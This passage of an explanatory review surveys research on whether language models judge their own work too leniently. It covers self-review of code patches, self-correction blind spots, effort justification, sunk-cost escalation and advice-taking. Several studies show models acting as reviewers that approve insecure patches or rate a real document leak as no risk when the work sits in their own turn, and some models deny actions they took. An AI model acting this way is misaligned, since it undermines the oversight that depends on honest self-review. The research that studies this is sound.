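So the judge put about one pair in 100 in the wrong order in a fresh context, and 8 to 11 pairs in 100 when the patch was in its own turn. (It is unclear which model these figures describe. The accompanying plot shows GPT-5's patches, while the text names Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge.)

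The AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings, so adding two points to every rating wouldn't change it. For it to fall, the ratings must have changed unevenly. Khullar and colleagues found that ratings rose more for failing patches than for passing ones, which brought the two groups closer together. This may be partly because a passing patch already rated nine out of ten can't gain much.

This result is harder to explain away than most evidence on self-preference. The patch was the same in every layout, so familiar style alone can't account for the change. Evaluator uncertainty can't account for it either, because the fresh-context ratings show the judge could tell the patches apart. But a score of 0.99 also suggests the patches were unusually easy to judge. Cuadron and Gupta's models, by contrast, misjudged nearly half the code they were given.

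In other tests, the models rated the risk of insecure code and of actions such as sending confidential documents to outsiders. In one of the code settings, a judge was five times as likely to approve an insecure patch when the patch appeared in its own turn. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a real document leak 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context but 0 when the leak appeared in its own turn. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common.

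The tests on computer actions give less clear evidence than those on code. In a fresh context, the model judged an action that an agent might take, but in its own turn it judged one that it had apparently already taken. Sometimes a model refused to accept that it had taken the action, or replaced it with a safer one. Khullar and colleagues excluded these cases, even though the models may have been most critical in them.

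Letting Claude Sonnet 4 do more hidden reasoning before it rated the risk of code did not consistently reduce the bias. The bias was sometimes weaker after long reasoning, but the researchers suspect this was a side effect of their method. The software removes the hidden reasoning from the conversation before the next question, so the turn that the model rates no longer quite matches the one it produced.

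### When another model wrote the patch

A follow-up question such as "how correct is that patch?" might raise ratings simply because it sounds friendlier than a request to assess a stranger's code. To check, Khullar and colleagues had models rate their own and one another's patches, and compared the ratings when a patch appeared in a fresh context with those when it appeared in an earlier assistant turn. The change was usually largest when the judge had really written the patch. Claude Sonnet 4 separated GPT-5's working patches from its broken ones with an AUROC of 0.99 even when they appeared in Claude's own turn, although friendlier wording should have raised those ratings too.

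Developers choosing a reviewer for a coding agent often test it on a fixed set of examples, usually from people or other models. A reviewer that sees the work in its own turn would look nearly perfect on such a set, and the developer would discover the drop in performance only after putting it to use.

More surprisingly, when ten models rated how harmful off-policy essays were, seven were harsher when the essay was in their own turn than when it was in the user's message. Gemma 3 27B was harsher by 2.42 points, while Claude 3.5 Haiku was more lenient by 0.74. The ten shifts average about half a point towards harshness. Position alone evidently doesn't make models lenient in general, though it did shift ratings in 200 computer-use scenarios that none of the models had produced.

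### A wrong answer in the model's own turn

In a different kind of test, *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) found that the position of an error strongly affected whether models corrected it, even though they had not made the error themselves. The same wrong answer appeared either in the user's message (the external condition) or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model could then continue (the internal condition). For example, the question might be what 1 + 1 makes, followed by "The answer is 3". A model replied that the answer was actually 2 when this sentence was in the user's message, but ended its turn without correcting the mistake when the sentence was in its own reply.

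Tsui used 286 trivial questions of this kind, 1,313 primary-school maths problems with one planted reasoning error each, and 448 harder maths problems with errors from real model-written solutions. The "blind spot" is the share of a model's ability to correct errors that disappears when the error is in its own turn:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn / accuracy with the error in the user's turn)

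Accuracy here is how often the model reaches the right final answer despite the error. On the primary-school problems, Llama 3.1 8B did so 65.2% of the time when the error came from the user and 1.9% of the time when it was in the model's own turn. Its blind spot, the relative drop in accuracy, was therefore 1 − 0.019 / 0.652, or 97.1%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that answered without reasoning at length first, and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

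Because the blind spot is a ratio, it can be similar even when the gaps in accuracy are very different. On the harder maths, Llama recovered from 18.1% of the user's errors and 2.0% of those in its own turn. That is a blind spot of 89%, close to the earlier 97%, but the gap in accuracy is 16 points instead of 63.

The main weakness of the comparison is that nobody asked the model to check anything. When a user states that 1 + 1 makes 3, the model has to write a reply. When the error is in the model's own reply, that reply already contains an answer and looks finished, so the model will most likely stop there. The blind spot may therefore show mostly that models don't reopen finished answers, rather than that they overrate them.

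### "Wait"

Tsui traces the problem to the examples that developers use to train chat models. In five widely used collections, the typical answer contained no words such as "wait", "however" or "hold on", which Tsui counts as signs of self-correction. Even at the 95th percentile, an answer contained only one. People who write example answers usually leave out their false starts. In two collections generated by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. The training data for a model trained on polished answers includes few examples of authors correcting themselves partway through, though it includes many of people correcting someone else.

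If models can correct their own errors but usually don't try, a small prompt should be enough to make them do it. Tsui added the word "Wait" after the planted error, and the average blind spot shrank by 89.3%. The table gives the average accuracy of the 14 models.

| Where the error was | Trivial questions | Primary-school maths | Harder maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's turn | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
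| Model's turn, followed by "But" | 92.2% | 61.1% | 43.0% |
| Model's turn, followed by "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |
| User's turn | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |

Adding "Wait" both stops the model from ending its reply and hints that something is wrong. Testing a neutral word such as "So" would have helped separate these effects. Every answer in the benchmark was wrong, so the table doesn't show how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a right answer.

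Training helped too. Tsui fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning examples that included corrections, and its blind spot shrank by 76.0%. More than 98% of the examples had nothing to do with maths, yet the model improved on maths problems, which suggests that it had picked up a habit rather than new knowledge. The smaller blind spot slightly overstates the improvement, though, because the model also got worse at correcting errors in the user's turn. On the primary-school problems, accuracy rose from 1.9% to 36.3% when the error was in the model's turn, but fell from 65.2% to 55.6% when it was in the user's turn. Without that fall, the blind spot on these problems would have been 44% instead of 35%.

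Models trained to reason at length had small blind spots or none. This is compatible with Khullar and colleagues' finding that longer reasoning didn't reduce leniency, because the two tests measure different things. Training on long reasoning teaches a model to reconsider without a prompt, a habit Tsui's models lacked. Khullar and colleagues' judges were asked directly to assess the patch, so they were already reconsidering it.

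Tsui also recorded the numbers that two small models computed internally as they read the last word of the error. The average difference between the two conditions gives a direction that reflects whose turn the error was in. When Tsui pushed Llama's numbers towards the user's side, its accuracy on the primary-school problems rose from 1.9% to 25.8%, while an equally strong push in a random direction had no effect. The strongest push sometimes made Llama write the marker that opens an assistant's turn before correcting the error, as if it were answering someone else's message. But "Wait" worked better while barely moving the numbers in this direction, so whose turn the error is in can't be the only thing that keeps a model from correcting itself.

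### Errors the models really made

Planted errors are useful because the experimenter knows that the model could do better, but a model's real mistakes may be ones it can't recognise, no matter where they appear. Tsui therefore took wrong answers that three small models had written and put each one in the user's message. The models recovered from between 4.3% and 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the subject. Llama 3.1 8B had recovered from 65.2% of the errors planted in primary-school maths. With its own wrong solutions to maths problems, it recovered from 4.3% in one collection and 9.9% in another, which included far harder problems.

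The headline figure of 64.5% is a poor guide to how many real mistakes a change of turn would fix, because at least 89% of these models' real errors remained after the change.

Even the small gain may not come from moving the errors to the user's turn. Tsui chose errors that the model had already left uncorrected, so the success rate in the model's own turn was zero by definition. On a second try, the model could correct some of them by chance. To show that the user's turn made the difference, Tsui would also have had to give the models a second try in their own turn.

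However, the test may understate how many faults the models detected, because it counted a success only when the model reached the right answer. A model can detect that a proof is broken without being able to fix it. A code reviewer only has to reject a bad patch, not write a better one, which is probably part of the reason Khullar and colleagues' judges did so well with their own failing patches in a fresh context. Their models were also far more capable than Tsui's three, which had seven or eight billion parameters.

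### Asking for the fault

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, closed the main gap in Tsui's design by telling the model to audit its reasoning in every condition. They planted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in the part of the conversation where the model reasons. In the comparison conditions, they repeated the same claim outside that part, such as in a user's message or a block labelled as memory. They checked whether the model explicitly identified the claim as wrong.

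Models flagged wrong claims far more often when the claims also appeared outside their own thinking. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, repeating the claim in at least one outside position significantly increased how often the model flagged it, and the best position added between 23 and 93 percentage points. Qwen2.5 72B, for example, flagged 16.7% of wrong claims in maths when they appeared only in its own thinking, 43.3% when a user's message repeated them and 70.0% when the memory block did.

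Pointing to the error by repeating it seems to explain only part of the effect, since a second copy inside the model's thinking added only 6.7 points. Setting off the claim with a plain tag that didn't identify a source added 23.3 points, and the memory block added another 30. General warnings did little to help. Telling Qwen that its earlier thoughts might contain errors lowered the rate to 3.3%.

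The final answers hardly changed. Qwen often reached the right result without mentioning the wrong step, so it mostly lacked the habit of explicitly rejecting a specific claim of its own. This matters little if the user wants only the answer, but it is a serious failing in a code review, where the user needs the list of faults. The evidence is thin, with 30 problems per combination. The effect on ordinary work is probably smaller, because the researchers kept only problems on which the model had already failed to correct the claim without being asked.

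In a more ordinary review task, a fresh context made little difference. For *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and planted five errors in each. The same model then reviewed them, either with the full history of how it had written them or in a new session with only the finished work. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of reported errors that were real with the share of real errors that were found. Reviews in a new session scored 28.6% and those with the full history scored 27.1%, a difference that could easily be chance. The new-session reviews found slightly fewer of the errors but also raised fewer false alarms.

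The first version of the study reported a clear advantage for the new session. Song later excluded one of the three runs with the full history, because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the results file. Without that run, the advantage was no longer significant. The null result doesn't contradict Khullar and colleagues, because they found the weakest effect for work that the judge had not produced, and the model in Song's study had not made the planted errors.

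### Labels on one scale

Khullar and colleagues also tested authorship labels. They showed the judge insecure patches in a fresh context and told it that it had written the patch, that another model had, or nothing about authorship. For a given model, the average ratings under the different labels were typically within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. This result is closer to that of Chae and colleagues than the two papers' descriptions suggest. Khullar and colleagues call the effect very weak, while Chae and colleagues treat 0.43 points on a scale from 1 to 7 as clear evidence of bias.

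In a third study, *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) gave 40 versions of language models the same proposed answers under different labels and asked them to rate how reliable each answer was, again from 1 to 7. To compare the three studies, the table divides each difference by the range of the scale.

| Study | Work judged | Difference between labels | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
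| Chae and colleagues | Story elements | 0.43 of 6 points | 7% |
| Chae and colleagues | Research proposals | 0.20 of 9 points | 2% |
| Khullar and colleagues | Insecure code | Up to about 0.5 of 10 points | Up to 5% |
| Satla and Nagaraj | Proposed answers | 0.10 of 6 points | 2% |

The figure for code is the spread within a model and could go in either direction, while the others are averages in favour of the judge's own work. Even so, a label seems to shift scores by a few per cent of the scale at most, and the effect is largest for the task whose quality is hardest to check. Khullar and colleagues call their label effect weak because presenting the work in the judge's own turn had a much larger effect.

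A small shift in ratings doesn't necessarily affect whether a model corrects a mistake. In one of Satla and Nagaraj's tests, 34 model versions corrected every wrong answer, whether it was labeled as their own or another model's. That test was too easy to reveal a difference. On a harder test of 60 public reasoning questions, 18 versions were 0.11 percentage points more accurate when the wrong answer was labeled as their own, a difference indistinguishable from zero.

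### Authorship or role?

A model's own work can differ from a stranger's in its label, the conversation turn it appears in, and whether the model actually wrote it. Labels have a small effect in a fresh context. The turn had a large effect in Tsui's experiments, where the model had written none of the errors. In Khullar and colleagues' code tests, the turn mattered mainly when the model had written the patch.

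Most of this disagreement probably comes from what the experimenters asked the models to do. Tsui's models could leave an error alone by stopping, but Khullar and colleagues' judges had to give a rating wherever the patch appeared. Chen, Su and colleagues' models named more errors outside their own thinking even when every prompt asked for an audit, which suggests that the difference in tasks isn't the whole explanation.

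The planted material also differed. Almost any model could have written "The answer is 3", so the sentence fits in the judge's turn. A whole patch by another model names and structures things differently from the judge's own code, so the judge may not treat the patch as its own even when it appears in the judge's turn. In that case, the true author matters only because the judge's real work makes the turn more convincing as its own. Khullar and colleagues similarly suggest that models recognise their own answers in some way, although models are poor at identifying their own writing when asked directly.

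The small off-policy effect may have a simpler explanation. According to an appendix to Khullar and colleagues' paper, the judges in the cross-model tests were told that a different model had produced the work. If so, those tests changed both the author and the label. Labels had little effect in a fresh context, but Kumaran and colleagues' result suggests that crediting work to another model can cancel the effect of its appearing in the model's own turn. The label could therefore have removed the leniency in the cross-model tests.

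Tsui avoids the word "authorship" for a related reason. The two conditions differ only in the marker that opens a turn. Because that marker changes both the apparent speaker and the position of the text, the experiment supports claims only about conversational role. To separate the causes, an experimenter would need to put a model's own patch and an equally flawed patch by another model in each kind of turn, under each label, and ask the same question each time.

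## Effort already spent

An agent may have made dozens of attempts at a patch before judging it, and the record of those attempts may still be in its context. People in that position tend to value the result more because of the work they put into it, even when that work didn't improve it.

The classic demonstration of effort justification is *The Effect of Severity of Initiation on Liking for a Group* (Aronson and Mills, 1959). The researchers recruited 63 college women for a discussion group about the psychology of sex. Some first had to read obscene words and two explicit passages aloud to a male experimenter. Others read milder words, and the rest read nothing. All then heard the same deliberately dull recording of the group. The women who had read the obscene material rated the discussion and its members more highly than the others did.

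Those women had suffered for the discussion but hadn't made it. *The IKEA Effect* (Norton, Mochon and Ariely, 2012) came closer to self-critique by having people fold paper cranes or frogs and then bid for what they had made. The folders bid an average of 23 cents. Other people bid 5 cents for the same amateur work and 27 cents for origami by experts, so the folders valued their own work almost as highly as outsiders valued an expert's. In further experiments with Lego sets and storage boxes, the extra value faded when people took apart what they had built or had to stop before the last steps.

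Effort can also keep people going when they should stop. Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, gave business students the accounts of an invented company with two divisions. Some students chose which division would receive $10 million for research, while others learned that an earlier executive had chosen. After seeing the results, all the students divided another $20 million between the divisions. Students whose own choice had turned out badly gave that division about $13 million, while those who had inherited the same bad choice gave it about $9 million. This effect became known as escalation of commitment, and it is why some organisations give the second decision to a different person.

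### The cause, and a large test of it

The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, which psychologists also use to explain why people come to prefer what they chose. Someone who went through a humiliating test to join a group is uncomfortable thinking that the group is boring. They can ease that discomfort by thinking better of the group, since they can't undo the test.

Much of the evidence for dissonance comes from a procedure called induced compliance, in which people write an essay against their own view. Their view should move towards the essay if they feel they chose to write it, but less or not at all if someone ordered them to, because they can then blame the order.

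Vaidis and colleagues (2024) tested this with 4,898 people in 39 laboratories, in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*. People who wrote against their own view ended up closer to the essay's position than people who wrote about something neutral. But having a choice about writing the essay made no significant difference, although dissonance theory predicts that it should. The origami bids don't depend on this result because that experiment didn't involve writing essays. Still, the result leaves dissonance, the proposed cause of effort justification, with weaker support than textbooks suggest.

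A rival explanation, self-perception theory, is that people work out what they think by looking at what they did, without feeling any discomfort. This theory is easier to apply to a language model, because a model can read a record of what it did and draw a conclusion from it, whether or not it feels anything.

### What could count as effort

A model doesn't tire, so "effort" has to mean something else, and there are at least three candidates. They lead to different predictions.

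One measure of a model's effort is the number of tokens it has produced. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses response length this way, as psychologists sometimes do with people, though length had only a weak correlation (0.18 to 0.30) with how motivated the models reported being. If the number of tokens matters, a model should rate the same answer more highly when it wrote more to reach it, even if most of that text was padding. Only tokens the model can still read could have this effect, so hidden reasoning that the software has deleted would not count.

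Effort could also mean the steps a model has taken, such as searches, edits and failed tests. If so, ten failed attempts should make the model more attached to its approach than ten irrelevant steps of the same length.

The effort could also be fictional, as when a prompt describes the twenty years a model has devoted to a project on which it has done no work. If a fictional history is enough to raise the model's rating of the project, the rating should rise even though the model has spent no tokens or steps on it.

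Even a rise in the rating wouldn't be enough to show effort justification, because a long record of work can be fair evidence of quality. A judge that treats the record as evidence should give the same credit to a stranger's record, while effort justification predicts that the judge will give extra credit to its own.

### Staw's experiment on a model

*Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) repeated Staw's experiment on o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI. In half of the trials the model chose where the $10 million went, and in the other half it played a newly hired executive who had inherited the choice. Each of the four combinations had 500 trials, and the figures show how much of the next $20 million went to the division that had received the original money.

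| | Model made the first choice | Model inherited it |
|---|---|---|
| Division did badly | $4.65 million | $5.18 million |
| Division did well | $14.41 million | $14.19 million |

After bad results, the model gave less to the division it had picked than to one that someone else had picked, the reverse of what Staw's students did. The difference is small next to the effect of the results, which changed the allocation by about $9 million or $10 million in both columns. It also may not come from responsibility for the choice. Barkett and colleagues told the model that made the first choice that senior management was watching and that its job depended on good judgment, but they didn't tell the model that inherited someone else's choice. That warning could have made the first model quicker to cut funding to a failing division.

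The model may also have recognised the test. The scenario kept the two divisions and the original dates of 1967 and 1972, and the model's training data probably covers Staw's work if it includes any management textbooks.

In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) designed experiments around that worry. Bose gave OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B textbook and invented decisions, with and without naming the psychological effect being tested, and measured whether a sentence about money already invested changed the model's willingness to continue a project. In people, that sentence raises the rate of continuing by roughly 35 percentage points. In the model, it made no difference in nine of twelve conditions and at most a 2-point difference in the other three. Naming the experiment didn't produce the effect either, although the same model went along with a group's obviously wrong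 answer 83% of the time when the prompt named the famous conformity experiment, and never when it didn't.

Bose's prompts stated that continuing had poor prospects and that stopping was more cost-effective, which made the answer obvious and left little room for a bias to show. Malberg and colleagues used more varied management scenarios and found a slight escalation in GPT-4o, at 0.12 on their scale from −1 to 1.

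### Two colleagues and a divorce

Barkett and colleagues did get heavy escalation from o4-mini in two other set-ups.

In one experiment, two copies of the model discussed the second investment after bad results. They escalated in 46.2% of trials when one copy was the boss and the other an adviser, and in 99.2% when the two were equals. A gap that large would matter for the teams of agents that companies now use, but the reported figures are inconsistent. The paper also gives 0.462 and 0.992 as the average share of the money that went to the consumer division in the two groups. Two groups of nearly equal size with those averages would have an overall average of 0.73, but the paper reports 0.487. The escalation rates appear to have been copied into the wrong column, so readers can't check how the researchers decided that a trial counted as escalation. The study also didn't include pairs who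 had inherited the first decision, so it can't separate loyalty to a past choice from something that happens whenever two agreeable models have to settle on a plan.

In the other set-up, the model played a fictional vice president of finance who had championed one division for more than two decades. The division was in decline and a rival was growing. His stock options depended on the failing division, his job and reputation were at risk, he was going through a divorce, and he had a child's college fees to pay. On average, the model gave the failing division 69% of a $50 million budget, and in 97% of trials it gave at least 60%.

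This looks much more like role-play than like a bias. Barkett and colleagues told the model to decide as a leader confronting sunk costs and worried about his legacy, and a competent writer given that brief would have him keep funding a losing investment. The stock options are also a problem, because someone who stands to gain personally if a division recovers has a selfish reason to fund it, unrelated to past spending. Every trial used the full persona, so nobody knows what the model would have done with the same two divisions and no persona. Bose had a similar problem in an experiment on returning favours. A model described as warm and cooperative agreed to a burdensome request every time, and one described as sceptical almost never did, whether or not anyone had done it a favour first. Bose uses the term "persona dominance" for cases like this, where the experiment ends up measuring the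 persona.

Two changes to the test would help to settle whether the model was biased or only playing a role. One is to tie the stock options to the healthy division and see whether the model still funds the division its character has devoted twenty years to. The other is to ask the model, after it has decided in character, which division it would advise a stranger to fund. If it readily names the healthy one, it was playing a role.

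The distinction is limited comfort to someone who deploys an agent, because the money goes to the wrong place either way. But role-play is easy to prevent by leaving the life story out of the prompt, and most coding agents are never given one.

### Ten steps down a dead end

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, gave models a record of actual steps, which is a better test than a story about effort. Each agent had to answer a question by searching a small collection of documents about invented people and organisations. For example, an agent might have to find out which organisation the curator of the "Norwick Trials" had founded. One chain of documents led from the curator to the answer, while another went through the organising committee and never reached it.

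Before an agent began, Xiao and Yu filled its context with up to ten searches along the useless chain, formatted as its own earlier actions. They then gave it twelve more searches or readings and recorded whether it ever switched to the productive chain. Control trials began with ten searches about irrelevant people, matched in layout and length, to separate the effect of steps along the useless chain from the effect of added tokens.

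The dead end made eight of the nine models less likely to switch. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next switched in every trial with no history, in 87% after the irrelevant searches and in 23.5% after the dead-end ones. Length and clutter account for 13 points of this 76.5-point fall, and the dead end itself accounts for the other 63.5. The switching rates of the other seven affected models fell by much less, between 3.6 and 17.4 points, including 15 for Claude Opus 5 and 5 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

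So failed steps can keep a model on a bad path, but the cause may not be the sunk-cost fallacy. After the ten searches, the prompt included an instruction to continue "from where you left off", and an agent following instructions could take that to mean staying on the committee's trail. The searches had also filled the context with the names of people on that trail, which are obvious search terms to try next.

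Xiao and Yu's test of ownership supports the same conclusion. They listed identical dead-end steps in the user's message, described either as work "you have done so far" or as notes from a previous assistant. If prior effort biased the models, they should have persisted more with steps described as their own. No model showed a detectable difference, and Qwen3-Next, which persisted the most overall, did so slightly more when the steps were attributed to the previous assistant. The models continued the steps they were given regardless of who was said to have taken them.

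Failures can also hurt an agent's later performance for a more mundane reason. A language model continues the kind of text it has been reading, so a history full of mistakes makes further mistakes more likely. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) inserted failed actions into the histories of agents doing household tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulator, and found that they lowered later success more than other insertions of the same length.

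The best sign of real persistence comes from a game that researchers designed to study it in people, in which players fill nets and can abandon one goal for another. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), GPT-5 stuck with its current goal more than people did and filled fewer nets on average. When it did switch, it was as good as people at picking the best option, so its lower score came from persisting too long. In this game the model had made the progress itself, and nobody had told it to continue. But persisting with a goal is different from overrating the result, and none of these experiments asked a model to rate anything.

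### Essays about Putin

Some of the psychologists who tested how models respond to an assigned identity also tested directly for dissonance. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or about a neutral topic in statistics, and then rate Putin as a leader. They told it to ignore the essay and give its true view. In one version they ordered it to write a particular essay. In the other they said it could choose freely, but that they already had plenty of one kind and could use more of the other.

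The table shows how far the ratings moved, in standard deviations, compared with a neutral essay under the same instructions. Each of the six groups had 150 trials.

| Essay | Ordered | "Free choice" |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | +0.95 | +1.24 |
| Against Putin | −0.81 | −1.09 |

About three-quarters of the shift happened even when the model was given no choice. That part can be explained without psychology, since a model that has just read a page of praise tends to produce more praise, and Lehr and colleagues accept this as a likely explanation. They base their argument on the remaining quarter. They argue that an offer of choice shouldn't affect a program that is merely continuing a text, so the model must have something that works like a sense of self. They also had Claude 3.5 rate the essays to check whether the "chosen" ones were simply more persuasive, and adjusting for those ratings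 didn't shrink the effect.

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, repeated the first part of the study, but in some trials the user supplied the essay instead of the model writing it. The model's ratings of Putin still moved. This is a good reason to doubt that writing the essay caused the change, but Cummins and colleagues didn't repeat the choice experiment, which the argument for a self depends on. Lehr and colleagues answer in *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025) that new data undercut the objection and that they never claimed the model was sentient.

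The choice effect needs explaining, but "humanlike" may be the wrong word for it. In the 39 laboratories, people showed the effect of the essay but no reliable effect of choice. GPT-4o showed the choice effect described in textbooks. Its training data presumably included those textbooks, and the offer of free choice used the standard wording of dissonance experiments, so it may have been reproducing a familiar result. A simpler possibility is that the two sets of instructions differ in tone. An author who agreed to write a piece is more likely to believe it than one who was ordered to, and a model that has learned how authors talk would reflect that difference whether or not it has a self.

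Effort plays almost no part in these results, because the essays in both versions took about the same work. The ratings were also of Putin rather than of the essay. The closest case in self-critique would be an agent that writes a proposal in favour of a design and then judges the design. It would probably be too quick to call the design good, and Cummins and colleagues' evidence suggests it might do the same after reading anyone's proposal.

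### Before the work and after it

If finishing a task made a model rate its work more highly, its estimates of success should be higher after the work than before. Kaddour and colleagues collected estimates before the work, at three points during it, and after it, on the same 100 programming tasks.

| Average estimate of success | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
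| Before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three-quarters | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Finished patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |

The models' estimates did not rise consistently from start to finish. GPT's rose by 3 points, Claude's fell by 3, and Gemini's fell by 22, mostly because it started near certainty. Most of the overconfidence was present before any code was written, so effort can't have caused it.

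In the middle rows, assessors became less confident as they saw more of the work. (The engineer whose estimate rose from 72% to 78% midway had an unusual case.) This doesn't fit well with the idea that a long record of work makes a model more confident, though the assessors were looking at unfinished work with the budget running out, which is a fair reason for lower confidence. However, confidence fell about as much on tasks that went on to succeed as on those that failed.

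Claude's average estimate then climbed back from 17% at the three-quarter mark to 61% for the finished patch. The last quarter of the work presumably helped, but the reviewer of the finished patch also saw a tidy set of changes without the false starts that had led to it. In one task, an assessor that had seen only the problem gave a 45% chance of success, because the agent would have to know the exact name of a browser setting. A reviewer that saw the patch found the logic sound and gave it 82%, but the patch failed. Models seem to give higher estimates when they see a clean result than when they see a struggle, which is nearly the opposite of effort justification.

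These assessors only read about another agent's labour or looked at its product. They are like someone bidding on origami after watching another person fold it, whereas the IKEA effect concerns the person who did the folding.

### The experiment nobody has run

The missing experiment would have a model rate the same piece of its own work after different amounts of effort. Song came close by comparing reviews made with the full history of the writing and reviews made with none of it. But the comparison included no amounts in between, and it measured how many planted errors the reviewers caught rather than how highly they rated the work.

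The effect of effort is hard to isolate because effort usually carries information. Nine failed attempts suggest a hard problem, and a sensible judge should trust the tenth a little less. Aronson and Mills avoided this with an initiation that revealed nothing about the quality of the discussion. A version for a coding agent could do the same by making the agent repeat lost work. The agent writes a patch, the software loses the file, and the agent has to write it again, once in some trials and ten times in others. The experimenter then puts the same patch, one that the model really wrote, in the last turn of every conversation. This substitution would be very hard to do with people, but a model has no memory outside the conversation to contradict it.

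The patch should pass its tests in half of the trials and fail in the other half, so that a higher rating can count as overrating. Some conversations should contain irrelevant steps of the same length instead of rewrites. Others should present the ten rewrites as another agent's log, with the same patch at the end. A few should have no history, only a sentence claiming that the patch took ten attempts.

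If the rating also rises after irrelevant steps, length is causing the rise. If it rises as much for the other agent's ten rewrites as for the model's own, the judge is treating effort as a sign of quality, mistakenly in this case. If the bare sentence is enough to raise the rating, the model is responding to an account of the work. Only a larger rise for its own rewrites, on failing patches as well as passing ones, would resemble the paper crane result. The experimenter could then use the other half of Norton, Mochon and Ariely's design and have the agent undo the patch before rating it, to see whether the extra value disappears.

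## Ideas from outside

Engineers speak of a not-invented-here syndrome when a team believes it holds a monopoly on knowledge in its field and ignores what outsiders produce.

### Research teams that stopped talking

The classic study, Katz and Allen's *An Empirical Test of the Not Invented Here (NIH) Syndrome* (1980), examined 50 project groups at the research facility of a large American corporation. Managers rated each group's performance out of seven. On one random day a week for 15 weeks, staff recorded whom they had talked to about work. Groups whose members had spent an average of 1.5 to 5 years on the project scored between 4.8 and 4.9, while those with an average of five years or more scored 4.07, slightly worse than brand-new groups. Among groups with an average above 2.5 years, the longer-standing ones also talked less with professionals outside the company.

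Not-invented-here bias would produce this pattern, but Katz and Allen never asked anyone what they thought of outside ideas. A 2015 review by Antons and Piller defines the bias as a negative attitude towards knowledge from outside sources, and a record of conversations doesn't show people's attitudes. The older groups also talked less among themselves, although Katz and Allen had expected a team that turned inward to talk more.

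Lost contact with outsiders doesn't explain much of the decline either. In the development groups, the correlation between tenure and performance was −0.39 before adjusting for outside contact and −0.42 after. In the technical service groups, it went from −0.44 to −0.36. Contact with the company's other divisions explained more of the decline in the development groups, and communication within the team explained more in the technical service groups, though each calculation used only 12 groups. The published version, *Investigating the Not Invented Here (NIH) syndrome* (1982), attributes the decline to reduced communication both inside the groups and with outside sources, but a team that had grown bored would also fit that description.

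### How much people move towards advice

Experiments on advice measure the treatment of outside ideas more directly. A person estimates some quantity, sees an adviser's estimate and then gives a final one. The weight of advice is how far the person moved, as a share of the distance to the adviser:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone guesses that a bridge is 200 metres long, hears an adviser say 300 and settles on 230. They moved 30 of the 100 metres towards the advice, so the weight on the advice is 0.3. Ignoring the adviser would give 0, splitting the difference 0.5 and adopting the advice 1. The formula can produce extreme values when the first guess and the advice are close together. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) describes an estimate that changed from 600 to 4,480 after advice of 544, which gives a weight of −69.3. The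 researchers discarded such values.

People usually give an adviser's opinion less weight than their own, which Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) called egocentric discounting in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023) reports that people typically moved their estimates almost 50% of the way towards advice they considered perfect, about 30% towards average advice and about 10% towards bad advice. If the adviser is as well informed as the person and makes independent errors, the best weight is 50%, so 30% is too low. But bad advice probably deserved less than 10%, and people who dismiss outsiders wouldn't be expected to give it too much weight. An average of 30% could also mean that three people in ten adopted the advice completely and the rest ignored it.

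A low weight on advice can't show whether people overrate their own estimate or underrate the adviser's, because the two weights always add up to one. They may be doing neither, since they know the reasons behind their own estimate and often see only the adviser's conclusion. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* suggests that discounting advice is also a sensible habit outside the laboratory, where trusting the wrong person can have serious consequences.

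An engineer who rejects an outside component may have good reasons. The component may not fit the existing system, or learning and maintaining it may take longer than building a replacement. A test for bias has to hold these factors constant and change only where the idea came from.

### Yielding and clinging

If models share the human bias, they should give others' answers less weight than their own, even when both are equally likely to be right. Multi-agent debate is a convenient way to test this. Several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and then answer again, usually with a majority vote at the end.

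Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, ran debates among five copies of the same model. Each copy saw its own previous answer and one peer's, both with their reasoning. Since the same model wrote both, neither should be better on average, and an even-handed agent should adopt its peer's answer as often as it keeps its own. Choi and colleagues looked only at cases where the two disagreed. Yielding, which they call conformity, is the share of those cases in which the agent took its peer's answer. Clinging, or obstinacy, is the share in which it kept its own. (The two needn't add up to one, because an agent can switch to a third answer.)

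The standard prompt told the agent which answer was its own. An anonymous version presented both simply as agents' opinions, in random order. The effect of knowing whose answer was whose is then:

identity bias = (yielding − clinging with labels) − (yielding − clinging without labels)

For Qwen2.5 32B on medical questions, this is (0.800 − 0.192) − (0.512 − 0.488), or 0.584. A positive figure means the labels pushed the agent towards its peer. The table shows the medical results for all five models.

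| Model | Yielding, labelled | Clinging, labelled | Identity bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 80.0% | 19.2% | +0.584 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70.9% | 27.4% | +0.408 |
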